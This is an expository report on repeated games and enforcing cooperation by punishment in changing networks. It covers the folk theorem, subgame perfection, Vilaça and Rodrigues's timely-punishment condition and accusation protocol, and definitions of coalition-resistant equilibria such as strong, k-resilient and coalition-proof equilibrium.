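# Enforcing cooperation by punishment when agents deviate in coalitions

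## How the threat of later punishment sustains cooperation

Self-interested agents can sometimes keep a cooperative agreement without a court or other outside authority to enforce it. They keep it because they expect to meet again, and an agent who breaks the agreement gains something today but is punished by the others so that it loses more later. Game theorists have studied such arrangements since the 1950s as repeated games. Computer scientists apply the same theory to networks of machines with different owners, such as file-sharing systems, where every owner wants to receive data but would rather not pay for the bandwidth to send any.

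This kind of punishment works only if the punisher learns of the breach in time. Suppose agent 1 takes a file from agent 2, sends nothing back, and never meets agent 2 again. Agent 3 will deal with agent 1 next week and could refuse to serve it if agent 2's report of the breach arrives by then. But if the report has to pass through agent 4, who is working with agent 1, agent 4 can drop it and agent 1 keeps its gain. Agents 1 and 4 form a coalition, a set of agents who choose their deviation from the agreement together. Agent 4 is an accomplice, a member who helps another member escape punishment.

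Vilaça and Rodrigues (2016), in *Accountability in Dynamic Networks*, worked out when agents in a changing network can punish a deviator who acts alone. They left collusion open, but conjectured that their conditions could be extended to it by requiring that no member of a coalition can interfere with news of a deviation. The original conditions exclude interference only by the deviator. Judging that conjecture requires the theory of the lone deviator, which is much older than the work on networks.

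### Repeated games and the folk theorem

In a repeated game, the same agents play the same "stage game" in every round. Each agent picks an action, and the actions together determine everyone's payoff, a number that measures how much an agent values the outcome. A strategy specifies what an agent will do next after every possible history of play. *Notes for Economics 200c* (Ali, 2011) sets out the simplest version of a repeated game, in which every agent observes all the others' past actions.

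Agents discount later payoffs, multiplying them by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 for each round of delay. A payoff of x that arrives t rounds from now is therefore worth δᵗx today, and a payoff of x in every round, starting with this one, is worth x/(1 − δ). Ali interprets δ either as a measure of impatience or as the probability that the game continues for another round.

On the second reading, it is important that nobody knows which round will be the last. If two agents know that round 100 is the last, neither can punish cheating in that round, so both will cheat. Cooperating in round 99 then brings no later benefit, so both will cheat in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, a known last round therefore makes cheating in every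 round the only equilibrium.

"Equilibrium" here means Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Two agents might still gain by changing their strategies together.

The other agents can push a deviator's payoff down only as far as its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff they can force on an agent that gives its best reply to their actions. Each combination of the others' actions leaves the agent with some payoff from its best reply, and the minmax payoff is the smallest of these. No equilibrium can hold an agent below its minmax payoff, because the agent could do better by giving its best reply in every round.

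The central result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give the classical version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. It applies to any payoffs that the agents could reach by some combination of actions and that give each agent more than its minmax payoff. If the agents discount the future little enough, some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields exactly these payoffs on average.

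The proof is short. Everyone plays their part in the agreement until some agent deviates, and from then on all the others hold that agent to its minmax payoff for ever. Write v for what an agent gets per round under the agreement, b for the most it could get in the single round in which it deviates, and m for its minmax payoff. Staying in the agreement is worth v/(1 − δ). Deviating is worth at most b now and m in every later round, which comes to b + δm/(1 − δ). The agent stays if the first figure is at least as large as the second, and a line of algebra turns that into

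δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − m).

Since v is larger than m, the right-hand side is less than 1, so a sufficiently patient agent always stays.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, when several agents deviate in the same round, the others ignore it and carry on as before. The proof allows this because Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by deviating alone. In practice, though, these strategies would let any two agents who cheat in the same round go unpunished.

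### Two agents exchanging values

Two agents meet in every round, and each has something the other wants. An agent gains β from receiving and loses 1 from sending, where β is greater than 1. This example simplifies the exchanges that Vilaça and Rodrigues study by leaving out the loss from receiving. Each agent decides whether to send before it knows what the other will do. The table gives agent 1's payoff first.

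| | Agent 2 sends | Agent 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 sends** | β − 1, β − 1 | −1, β |
| **Agent 1 withholds** | β, −1 | 0, 0 |

Withholding raises an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other agent does, so in a single round both withhold and both get 0. This is also the minmax payoff, because the worst agent 2 can do to agent 1 is send nothing, and agent 1's best reply is to send nothing back.

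Suppose the agents repeat the exchange under a grim trigger, where each cooperates until someone defects and never cooperates again after that. An agent who keeps sending gets (β − 1)/(1 − δ), while one who withholds gets β once and 0 afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds if (β − 1)/(1 − δ) is at least β, that is, if δ is at least 1/β. When β is 4, the threshold is 0.25. At that threshold, getting 3 in every round is worth 3/0.75 = 4, the same as an agent gets by withholding once. If δ is the chance that the relationship continues after each round, 0.25 means that it lasts one and a third rounds on average, so a valuable exchange can sustain cooperation even when the agents expect few further rounds. The threshold is higher for less valuable exchanges, rising to 0.8 when β is 1.25.

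A temporary punishment can be enough. Suppose both agents withhold for one round after a breach and then resume exchange. The cheat saves 1 and loses δ(β − 1) in the following round, so with β at 4 this punishment deters any agent whose δ is at least one third. With β at 1.25, the cheat loses only 0.25 per round of punishment before discounting, so a punishment of four rounds or fewer cannot deter cheating, however patient the agents are.

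The threat of later punishment sustains cooperation more easily between two agents than in a network. With two agents, the victim of a breach sees it, knows who did it, and meets the culprit again in the next round. In a network, all of these conditions may fail. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much they matter. It tested language models in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by free-riding on the others. The models consistently defected in single rounds. Repetition with a fixed partner supported cooperation, but cooperation fell drastically when partners changed from round to round, even though each model could look up its new partner's past interactions.

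### Why the punishers must be willing to punish

A Nash equilibrium can rest on empty threats. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) point out in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* that the basic folk theorem has this flaw, because its strategies require agents to punish even when punishing hurts them. After an agent deviates, the others may do better by not punishing, and an agent who foresees this will not be deterred by the threat.

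The usual remedy is to require the strategies to be subgame perfect, meaning that they form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories in which an agent has already broken the agreement. There are infinitely many histories and ways to deviate, but the one-shot deviation principle, which Ali proves for repeated games with discounting, simplifies the check. If no agent can gain after any history by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it, then no agent can gain by deviating alone for longer.

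Grim trigger passes the test in the exchange example. After a breach both agents withhold, and an agent who expects the other to withhold forever has no reason to send. Modica (2025) shows more generally that playing an equilibrium of the stage game in every round, whatever has happened before, is subgame perfect. Agents can therefore back any agreement that gives all of them more than such an equilibrium with a credible threat to revert to it.

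Harsher punishments are harder to sustain. In one example from Fudenberg and Maskin, an agent who punishes another loses 2 in every round, while the agent being punished gets 0. The punisher will go through with this only if refusing would bring a longer punishment, and the agents who impose that punishment must in turn be threatened with an even longer one. With discounting, each longer punishment requires a discount factor δ closer to 1, and no fixed δ below 1 sustains them all.

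Two agents can sustain cooperation with a penalty of fixed length. After a breach, each agent keeps the other's payoff low for a set number of rounds. If either agent departs from this, the count restarts, so refusing to take part only postpones the return to cooperation. With three or more agents, those who punished are also rewarded with a permanent, slightly higher payoff than they would otherwise receive once the penalty is over.

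Rewarding agents for punishing a deviator works only if the agents' payoffs can vary separately. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three agents each choose between two options and always receive the same payoff, 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives anyone an average payoff below 1/4, because whoever punishes suffers as much as the victim. For much the same reason, accomplices who share a deviator's profits are likely to be poor punishers.

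Subgame perfection rules out little when agents have observed different things. If agent 2 tells agent 3 that agent 1 cheated, agent 3 cannot tell whether agent 1 cheated or agent 2 is lying, and whether punishing is worthwhile may depend on which is true. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) addresses this problem by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, each agent assigns probabilities to the histories that fit what it has observed, and each decision must be part of an optimal plan for the rest of the game, given those beliefs.

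As long as everyone keeps to the agreement, agents' beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. After a breach the rule can't be applied, because the breach had zero probability under those strategies. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) describes the standard fix, which is to compute beliefs as if agents took every available action with some small probability, then let those probabilities shrink towards zero.

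Vilaça and Rodrigues strengthen this definition to require that no agent gain by deviating, whichever permitted network it is in. The small probabilities in their construction are independent across agents. They prove that a deviator whose observations are consistent with having acted alone will believe that nobody else deviated. This belief is sensible for a lone deviator, but members of a coalition act on a common plan, and an equilibrium test that changes one strategy at a time does not cover the gains they could make from that plan.

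### What a punishment scheme needs

Punishment of this sort works only if someone who can punish notices the deviation, the punishers blame the right agent, and the penalty outweighs the gain from deviating. The exchange example illustrates the margins between penalty and gain.

With β at 4 and δ at 0.9, an agent gains 1 from a single breach but forfeits 27 if it loses all future exchange. A one-in-27 chance of detection is therefore enough to deter the breach. But the penalty cannot push an agent below its minmax payoff, so a harsher threat cannot make up for a vanishing chance of detection. If an accomplice is certain to keep the breach hidden, no penalty will deter it.

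Suppose that in each round there is a chance q that a false accusation permanently ends an honest agent's cooperation. This reduces the value of honest behaviour in the same way as lowering the discount factor from δ to δ(1 − q). With β at 1.25 and δ at 0.9, cooperation collapses once q exceeds 1/9. Records of past conduct can also mislead. If a record shows only that agent 3 once refused to send, others cannot tell whether agent 3 was cheating or punishing a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues therefore see a use for records that also cover the past conduct of an agent's previous partners, because these let agents identify those who fail to punish when they should.

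Punishment deters an agent from deviating only if the loss it imposes, after discounting, exceeds the gain from deviating, so both the size and the timing of the punishment matter. The agents whose turn it is to punish must also carry it out.

Members of a coalition can weaken the threat of punishment by suppressing the report of a breach, blaming someone else, or going easy on the deviator when their turn to punish comes.

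## Enforcing exchange against one deviator in a changing network

Most proofs of the folk theorem assume that agents learn about breaches from a source outside the game. In Vilaça and Rodrigues's model, agents learn about one another only from the messages they exchange, over a network whose links keep changing. News of a breach may have to pass through the agent who committed it.

### The network and the exchanges

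Time is divided into rounds. In each round, a graph specifies which of the n agents are neighbours, meaning that they can exchange messages. An evolving graph is the sequence of these graphs. Every message arrives in the round it is sent, and only the addressee sees it. An agent can therefore cheat one neighbour and treat another well in the same round without the second one noticing.

An "adversary" picks the evolving graph before the first round. Computer scientists use this word when a result has to hold in the worst case, which here means for any graph the adversary picks. This adversary is oblivious, meaning that it fixes the links of every round without regard to what the agents will send. The assumption suits networks that change for reasons outside the agents' control, such as radio links between devices that people carry. It also means that agents cannot change their links, whether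 to avoid punishment for deviating or to reach a deviator and punish it.

The agents do not know the evolving graph. At the start of each round, each agent learns who its neighbours are, and perhaps more, such as how many neighbours each of those has. All agents also know the set G\* of evolving graphs from which the adversary must choose. This set represents their general knowledge of the network, for example that every round's graph is connected. Vilaça and Rodrigues show what properties G\* must have for cooperation to last.

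In every round, each pair of neighbours has values to exchange, such as pieces of a file. Both choose an action at the same time, and each sees the other's choice only at the end of the round. There are four actions:

- **Defect:** send nothing.
- **Cooperate:** send the value, together with reports about the conduct of other agents.
- **Punish:** send messages, but in a way that imposes a loss on the neighbour, for instance by sending garbage instead of the value.
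- **Avoid punishment:** refuse to bear the loss, and go without the neighbour's value.

As before, receiving a value adds β to an agent's payoff and sending subtracts 1, whether the agent is cooperating or punishing. Receiving messages now also subtracts α. A punishment of strength c subtracts cπ from the punished agent's payoff, where π is the loss from one unit of punishment. An agent therefore gets the following payoff from a neighbour, before subtracting 1 for its own sending.

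| What the neighbour does | What the agent gets from it |
|---|---|
| Cooperates | β − α |
| Punishes at strength c | β − α − cπ |
| Defects | 0 |

An agent that avoids a punishment loses nothing and gains nothing from that neighbour. Garbage fits the scheme if π is at least β, because the loss then cancels the value that the garbage replaced. An agent's payoff for the round is the sum of its payoffs from all its neighbours, and the agent discounts later rounds by δ as before. Exchange is worthwhile only if β is greater than 1 + α. The two-agent example in the previous section is the special case in which α is zero and the same two agents are neighbours in every round.

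A protocol assigns a strategy to every agent. It enforces accountability if it is an equilibrium in which agents always cooperate until someone deviates.

### A best reply on every permitted network

An agent deciding whether to cheat would like to know whom it will meet later. Sequential equilibrium, as Kreps and Wilson defined it, lets each agent act on probabilities, which here would include the probabilities of future links. Vilaça and Rodrigues do not want to assume that agents know these probabilities, so for them equilibrium requires each agent's strategy to be a best reply on every permitted evolving graph taken separately.

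They call a protocol σ\* that meets this requirement a G\*-oblivious adversary perfect equilibrium. The definition uses information sets. An information set of agent i contains all the histories that i cannot tell apart, given what it has observed. There must be a consistent system of beliefs such that, for every evolving graph G in G\*, every agent i, every information set I that i can reach on G, and every other strategy σᵢ that i might adopt,

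u(σ\* | G, I) ≥ u(σᵢ, σ\*₋ᵢ | G, I).

The left-hand side is agent i's expected discounted payoff from that point on if everybody follows the protocol. The right-hand side is its payoff if i switches to σᵢ and the others keep following the protocol. Agents still hold beliefs about what the others have done, but the condition does not depend on their beliefs about the network. Vilaça (2016), who develops the paper further in the doctoral thesis *Sustaining Cooperation in Dependable Systems*, interprets the definition to mean that no agent would gain by deviating even if it knew which graph the adversary had picked. If G\* contains a single graph, the definition reduces to sequential equilibrium.

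The inequality must hold at every information set, including those where an agent has just seen a breach. Such an agent must find it worthwhile to punish and to pass on reports, so the protocol cannot rely on threats that agents would not carry out.

### How news of a breach reaches a punisher

Suppose agent i cheats agent j in round m, and some agent l meets i later. To define when l can have heard about the breach by then, Vilaça and Rodrigues use a notion from earlier work on dynamic networks. Agent j causally influences agent l between rounds m and m′ if m comes before m′ and one of two things holds:

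- j and l are the same agent; or
- j has a neighbour o in some round m″, and o causally influences l between rounds m″ and m′.

Applying the second clause repeatedly gives a journey, a path through the evolving graph whose links occur in chronological order. The model imposes this order, though the formula leaves it implicit. Agent j sees the breach only at the end of round m, so it can report it only from round m + 1 onwards. Each subsequent agent can pass the report on only in a later round than the one in which it heard it.

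Agent j causally influences l *without interference from i* if the definition of causal influence still holds when i may not serve as the neighbour o at any step, so the journey never passes through the deviator i.

When agents i and j meet in round m, a punishment opportunity of i for that meeting is a later meeting between i and an agent l whom j has causally influenced by then, without interference from i. The agent l can be j itself, so a victim that meets the culprit again always has an opportunity to punish it.

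The network satisfies **timely punishments** if there is a number ρ such that, whenever an agent i meets a neighbour j in a round m on any evolving graph in G\*, agent i has a punishment opportunity for that meeting before round m + ρ. The same ρ must work for all graphs, agents and rounds.

In the four-agent example from the beginning, whether agent 3 can punish agent 1 depends on the order of meetings. Agent 1 cheats agent 2 in round 1. Agent 2 meets agent 4 in round 2, agent 4 meets agent 3 in round 3, and agent 3 meets agent 1 in round 4. Agent 3 hears of the breach one round before meeting agent 1, so round 4 is a punishment opportunity. If the meetings of rounds 2 and 3 are swapped, agent 4 meets agent 3 before hearing of the breach, and the opportunity disappears even though the same pairs meet. It also disappears if everyone agent 2 meets after the breach can reach agent 3 only through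 agent 1.

Agent 4 could be agent 1's accomplice, and the definition would still count the route through agent 4 as free of interference.

### How late a punishment can come

The bound ρ matters because agents discount. Let α be zero, and suppose an agent skips one send. It saves 1 now. Suppose further that the whole punishment consists of losing one value, worth β, d rounds later. Seen from today that loss is worth βδᵈ, so the threat deters the breach if

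βδᵈ ≥ 1.

With β at 4 and δ at 0.9, a loss 13 rounds away is worth about 1.02 today, and a loss 14 rounds away only about 0.92. The punishment must therefore come within 13 rounds of the breach. Since the victim can first report in the round after the breach, there is time for twelve successive messages between the victim and the punisher, provided that each link is available as soon as it is needed. Each round in which an agent holds the news but meets nobody useful to pass it to leaves time for one fewer message.

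The table gives the longest delay, in rounds, at which the loss of one value still deters the breach.

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1.25 | none | 2 | 22 |
| β = 4 | 2 | 13 | 137 |
| β = 10 | 3 | 21 | 229 |

Patience matters far more than the value of the exchange. Raising β from 4 to 10 at δ = 0.9 adds eight rounds, while raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 at β = 4 adds 124.

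Harsher penalties help only a little. Suppose the others shut the agent out forever, starting d rounds after the breach, and the agent loses a net 3 in every round from then on. At δ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 30 when the exclusion starts, compared with 4 for a single lost value, but this raises the longest permissible delay only from 13 rounds to 32. Doubling a penalty at this discount factor adds six or seven rounds. So if delays can grow without limit, no penalty of fixed size is enough.

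### Why no protocol can manage without timely punishments

Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that no protocol enforces accountability if G\* does not satisfy timely punishments. The condition can fail in two ways. There may be a meeting after which the deviator never faces a punishment opportunity, or an opportunity may follow every meeting but with no upper limit on the delay.

The proof constructs an "evasive strategy" in which agent i does not send its value to agent j in round m. From that round on, i keeps track of an imaginary history in which it did send the value and does whatever the protocol prescribes for that history, including randomising with the same probabilities.

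In round m + 1, the agents that j's news has not reached have seen exactly what they would have seen had i cooperated, since only j saw the breach. In each later round, an agent that the news has still not reached has exchanged messages only with other such agents, and possibly with i, which acts as if it had cooperated. By induction, what these agents see has the same probabilities as if nobody had deviated, so they treat i the same way. As long as i meets only such agents, its payoffs are what they would have been, apart from the 1 it saved by deviating.

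It may seem that news could get around by way of i, and that the proof has to deal with this separately. For a lone deviator it does not. Before news can pass through i, some agent who already has it must meet i, and that meeting is itself a punishment opportunity. The first informed agent to meet the deviator has therefore always heard by a journey that avoids the deviator. (This no longer holds once i has an accomplice, who can stop the news without ever meeting i.)

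Let y be the largest difference that a single interaction can make to an agent's payoff. From round m + ρ on, the others can reduce i's payoff by at most yn per round. Discounted to round m, these losses total at most δ^ρ·yn/(1 − δ). If ρ is large enough, this total is less than 1, and i gains by cheating. Timely punishments fail for every ρ, including this one, so some permitted graph contains a meeting at which i can profit by cheating.

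For example, suppose there are ten agents, β = 4, α = 0 and δ = 0.9, and withholding is the harshest punishment neighbours can impose on one another. A single interaction then yields between −1 and 4, so y is 5. The bound drops below 1 when ρ reaches 59. A culprit therefore gains from a breach that stays hidden from everyone they meet for 59 rounds, even if all the others then punish them as harshly as they can forever.

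The theorem holds partly because its solution concept is strict. Suppose agent 1 believes that the report is equally likely to arrive by the next round or never to arrive, depending on the graph. With the same β and δ, the threat of losing one value amounts to an expected loss of 1.8, more than the 1 that agent 1 would save by cheating, so it would cooperate. The protocol still fails Vilaça and Rodrigues's test because agent 1 would gain by cheating on the graph where the report never arrives. Their result rules out protocols that deter cheating on every permitted network, but leaves open whether uncertainty about the network could deter agents with suitable beliefs.

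Vilaça also qualifies the theorem for neighbours who can send several messages back and forth within a round. Suppose agent 2 sends its value first and agent 1 answers. If agent 2 sends nothing, agent 1 can punish it immediately by not answering, so the protocol needs a later threat only against agent 1, who moves last. Vilaça therefore distinguishes weak timely punishments, which require an opportunity to punish at least one of the two agents for every meeting, from strong timely punishments, which require an opportunity to punish each of them. Vilaça proves that the weak condition is necessary for any protocol, and that the strong one is necessary when each meeting consists of a single simultaneous exchange, but leaves for future work whether the weak condition can ever be sufficient.

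### A protocol for valuable exchanges

Timely punishments guarantee that someone who knows of the breach will meet the culprit soon. They do not guarantee that this agent can hurt the culprit enough, or that the culprit will submit. Vilaça and Rodrigues show that the condition is sufficient if exchanges are "valuable". By this they mean that neighbours can scale a punishment to the number of offences, that π is greater than n, and that

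β > 1 + α + ρπ.

In the protocol, every agent keeps reports of whether each other agent defected against somebody in each of the last ρ rounds. A report of a defection is called an accusation. In every round, neighbours exchange their reports along with their values, and each copies the accusations that are new to it, ignoring whatever the neighbour reports about itself. If an agent receives nothing from a neighbour, it adds an accusation against that neighbour.

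Without cryptography, a round has three steps. Neighbours first send each other their reports, so that each learns how many accusations the other holds against it. Each then sends one "penance" for every such accusation, a message whose only purpose is to reduce its sender's utility by π. Finally, they exchange values only if both have sent everything required in the first two steps.

In the example with four agents, agent 2 accuses agent 1 at the end of round 1. Agent 4 copies the accusation in round 2, and agent 3 does so in round 3. In round 4, agent 3 presents it to agent 1, who sends a penance, and the two then exchange values as usual. Unlike a grim trigger, this punishment does not stop the exchange of values. The accusation lapses when it is more than ρ rounds old, so agents need only limited memory.

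Agent 1 has three ways of trying to do better, and each fails:

- **Refusing the penance.** An agent can face at most ρ accusations, one for each round on record. By refusing to pay, it saves at most 1 + α + ρπ, and it loses the neighbour's value β, which by assumption is worth more.
- **Defecting.** An agent has fewer than n neighbours, so by cheating all of them in one round it saves less than n. Within ρ rounds it meets someone who holds the accusation and charges it π. That is worth at least δ^ρ·π today, which exceeds n if δ is close enough to 1.
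- **Lying.** The others ignore what an agent reports about itself. It also cannot cancel an accusation by keeping quiet, because a single journey that avoids it is enough to deliver the news. Lies about other agents do not change its own payoff.

Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that the one-shot deviation principle also holds for their solution concept, so it is enough to check single deviations of this kind. The protocol therefore enforces accountability whenever the network satisfies timely punishments and the agents are patient enough.

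The assumption about β is demanding. With four agents and ρ = 4, π must exceed 4, so β must exceed 17. If the designer chooses a larger π, the protocol works with less patient agents but requires a larger β. If π is 5, β must exceed 21, and the condition δ⁴·5 ≥ 4 requires δ to be at least about 0.95. If π is 8, a δ of 0.85 suffices, but β must exceed 33. These thresholds are specific to the protocol, and cooperation is sometimes possible below them. For two agents who meet in every round, the assumption requires β above 5, but the grim trigger of the previous section works with β = 4.

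Encryption lowers this requirement. Vilaça and Rodrigues borrow a technique from BAR Gossip, an earlier data-sharing system. Neighbours first send their values in encrypted form, then the penances, and finally the keys. An agent who cheats at the last step saves at most the cost of sending a key, so a small penance outweighs the gain. If sending a key costs κ times as much as sending a value, a β above 1 + nρκ is enough. With four agents, ρ = 4 and κ = 0.01, that threshold is 1.16.

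The encrypted version requires that agents be unable to break the encryption. It also depends on their beliefs, because an agent that performs a penance cannot yet check that the encrypted message contains the value. The agent performs the penance because, under the beliefs that the equilibrium prescribes, it expects the neighbour to have sent the value. Vilaça also requires the network to offer a route that is fast enough when accusations cross only one link per round. Agents send accusations only in the first step of the encrypted version, whereas in the thesis's version without encryption they send them in all three steps, so news can cross several links within one round.

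Both versions assume that receiving messages does not lower an agent's utility, which is reasonable where downloading uses far fewer resources than uploading. Without this assumption, the punisher, agent 3, would lose by collecting a penance and might prefer to forget the accusation.

As it stands, agent 3 neither gains nor loses by collecting penances, and the same is true of agent 4 when it passes on the accusation. Agents include reports in messages they have to send anyway, so leaving one out saves nothing. This indifference is enough for an equilibrium, but it also means that a small favour from agent 1 would make agent 4 drop the report.

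The protocol can also punish a culprit several times for one breach, because everyone who holds the accusation demands a penance for as long as it remains on record. This is harmless when β is high, since even an agent who owes many penances prefers performing them to going without the benefit. When β only just exceeds the cost of an exchange, repeated punishment becomes a problem, and Vilaça and Rodrigues need a further condition, eventual distinguishability, which lets punishers coordinate.

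### File sharing between users with different interests

Vilaça and Rodrigues give file sharing, such as BitTorrent, as an example of where timely punishments can fail. Users with similar interests exchange files often, while users with different interests do so only occasionally. Suppose agent 1 collects films, agent 2 collects music, and they meet once. Agent 1 takes a file and sends nothing back. Agent 2 can tell other music collectors, but agent 1 may never deal with them. The film collectors could punish agent 1 soon, but agent 2 may have no way of reaching them.

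If the two groups never meet again except through agent 1, agent 1 can escape punishment by keeping quiet. If they do meet again, but the intervals between meetings can become arbitrarily long, agent 1 will still gain from some breaches, even if every breach is eventually discovered. With β = 4, δ = 0.9 and a punishment that takes away one value, deterring agent 1 requires that news always travel from agent 2 to someone who meets agent 1 within 13 rounds. An average of 13 rounds would not be enough, because agent 1 could cheat when the news is slow.

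It is less clear how much this tells us about real file sharing. Vilaça and Rodrigues argue from how such networks form but don't measure any of them. Their definition is also strict, since a single kind of unsafe meeting rules out accountability, even if nearly all exchanges are between users who meet repeatedly. BitTorrent fits the model only partly. Vilaça names it as an example of a network that users build themselves, but the model assumes that agents' actions don't affect whom they meet. Users who choose their partners could refuse to deal with strangers, which agents in the model can do only by defecting.

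In this case, agent 1 can get away with cheating even if both groups have many links and exchange files in every round. The agents who hear about the cheating are not the ones who meet agent 1 soon afterwards, and every journey between these two sets of agents passes through agent 1.

### What the authors write about collusion

Vilaça and Rodrigues devote three sentences at the end of their paper to collusion, which they call an open issue. They conjecture that, in both the necessary and the sufficient conditions, the ban on interference could extend to every member of a coalition. They add that under such conditions their equilibrium strategies "are resilient to collusion".

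Vilaça repeats this in the thesis almost word for word. In the thesis's conclusion, Vilaça is a little more guarded and expects the results to extend to collusion "with minimal changes in the protocols", which suggests that the unmodified protocols would not withstand it. In another chapter, on how agents can agree on a common value when some of them may crash, Vilaça states that a small variant of the strategy also works against coalitions, but that proving this seems significantly more complicated.

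Neither work proves the claim about exchanges as a theorem. They also don't specify how large a coalition may be, what it would have to gain for its deviation to count, or whether its members can pay one another. The proofs described above assume a lone deviator both in the definition of non-interference and in the spread of the accusation, which travels along a journey only because every agent on it follows the protocol.

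Vilaça and Rodrigues rely on this explicitly in one passage. They note that if agent 1 cheats agent 2, and agent 2 then cheats agent 3, the others can forgive agent 1's breach. Agent 1 could not have expected agent 2 to deviate, so the prospect of forgiveness played no part in its decision to cheat. That prospect would have played a part if agents 1 and 2 had planned both breaches together.

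## What it means for an agreement to withstand coalitions

Vilaça and Rodrigues conjecture that their strategies resist collusion, but whether they do depends on how resistance is defined. Suppose agent 1 cheats agent 2, and its accomplice, agent 4, drops agent 2's report. Agent 1 gains, while agent 4 neither gains nor loses, because passing on a report does not lower an agent's utility in their protocol. Under some definitions the two have defeated the agreement, but other definitions require both of them to gain.

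### Whether every member has to gain

Write σ for the agreement. A coalition C departs from it by adopting other strategies τ while everyone outside C keeps to σ, and uᵢ(τ, σ) is what member i then gets. The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed the oldest test in 1959. An agreement is a strong equilibrium if, for every coalition C and every plan τ, at least one member i of C has

uᵢ(τ, σ) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

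An agreement withstands coalitions if no coalition can make all its members better off by deviating together. If this holds for all coalitions of at most k agents, the agreement is k-strong. A 1-strong agreement is just a Nash equilibrium.

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) set a stricter condition in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. Their k-resilient equilibrium requires the inequality to hold for every member of C, so that no coalition of at most k agents can make even one member better off. They require this because one agent in a computer network may have hijacked the others' machines, may threaten them, or may gain enough to pay them to go along.

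The term "k-resilient" has two meanings in the literature. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) uses it for the weaker condition, where a deviation counts only if all members gain, and calls the 2006 condition "strongly k-resilient". *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) and *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) make the same distinction, while *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) keeps the 2006 meaning. This report uses "k-resilient" in the 2006 sense and calls the weaker condition "k-strong".

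This difference settles one version of the conjecture, because no protocol for the exchanges of the previous section can be 2-resilient. Suppose two agents meet while everyone is cooperating. One sends nothing, and the other behaves from then on as if the value had arrived. Nobody else saw their messages, so nobody punishes, and the first agent keeps the 1 it saved. Its partner loses a value worth β, but 2-resilience fails if even one member of the coalition gains. This deviation works on every network in which two agents ever meet, however well news travels, because only those two know about it. The conjecture is therefore false if "resilient to collusion" means k-resilient for some k above 1, so it has to be about k-strong equilibrium or something close to it.

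k-resilience is attainable where a penalty hits all members of the coalition at once. Abraham and colleagues' 2006 paper gives an example in which each of n agents holds one share of a secret, and reconstructing the secret takes all n shares. In every round a trusted mediator hands out fresh shares, which encode the real secret with probability p and otherwise encode nothing. The agents send their shares to one another, and if anyone withholds one, everybody stops for good. A coalition that withholds therefore gets the secret for itself with probability p, and otherwise never learns it. If learning the secret together is worth 1 to each agent, learning it without the others at most 3, and never learning it 0, withholding pays only when p is above one third. With a smaller p, no coalition of up to n − 1 agents can make even one member better off. Abraham and colleagues also show how the agents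 can do without the mediator.

The same paper allows for up to t agents with unexpected aims, such as altruists who want more agents to learn the secret. The 2007 paper defines the corresponding equilibrium, which it calls (k, t)-robust. It has two parts:

- **Immunity:** no group of at most t agents can lower the payoff of anyone outside the group, whatever the group does.
- **Resilience:** whatever those t agents do, no coalition of at most k others can gain, even with their help.

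Exchanges fail the first part, immunity, when t is 1 or more. A machine that crashes sends nothing, and a neighbour that has just sent it a value gets −1 from the encounter instead of β − 1. Abraham and colleagues mention a weaker notion, due to Kfir Eliaz, that drops immunity and requires only that the remaining agents' strategies stay best replies whatever the t agents do. This requirement is more promising for a file-sharing network, where some machines will always fail.

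### Plans that the members would abandon

Strong equilibrium can be too strict. In a single round of the two-agent exchange, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to withhold. Both would be better off if they switched to sending together, so the single exchange has no strong equilibrium. But the agents are unlikely to make that switch, since each would rather withhold if it expected the other to send.

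Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider agents who can discuss their plans freely but cannot bind themselves to them. A coalition's plan to deviate is therefore a threat only if it is self-enforcing. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, state the definition, starting with the smallest coalitions. Any deviation by a single agent is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits everyone in that smaller group. An agreement is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. By this test, withholding in the single exchange is coalition-proof.

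*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) studies an intermediate notion, semi-strong equilibrium, in which a coalition's plan only has to be a Nash equilibrium among its members. No single member can gain by abandoning the plan alone, but several members might gain by abandoning it together.

Whether a network protocol can rely on colluding agents to betray each other depends on who they are. If agents 1 and 4 are two machines with one owner, neither will betray the other, so coalition-proofness is the wrong test. Even agents with separate owners may stay loyal if they expect to do business again, since the threats that sustain cooperation in a whole network can also sustain collusion between two of its members. A designer worried about either case has to rule out all joint deviations, including those that look unstable in a single round.

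### Coalitions that cannot form

Another way to weaken strong equilibrium is to restrict which agents can deviate together. Laraki (2014), in *Coalitional Nash Equilibria*, fixes a list of permitted coalitions in advance and requires that no coalition on the list can make all its members better off by deviating together. This gives Nash equilibrium if the list contains only single agents, k-strong equilibrium if it contains all coalitions of at most k agents, and strong equilibrium if it contains all coalitions. One might leave out coalitions such as those between extreme-left and extreme-right parties, or between firms that operate in different areas, to use two of Laraki's examples.

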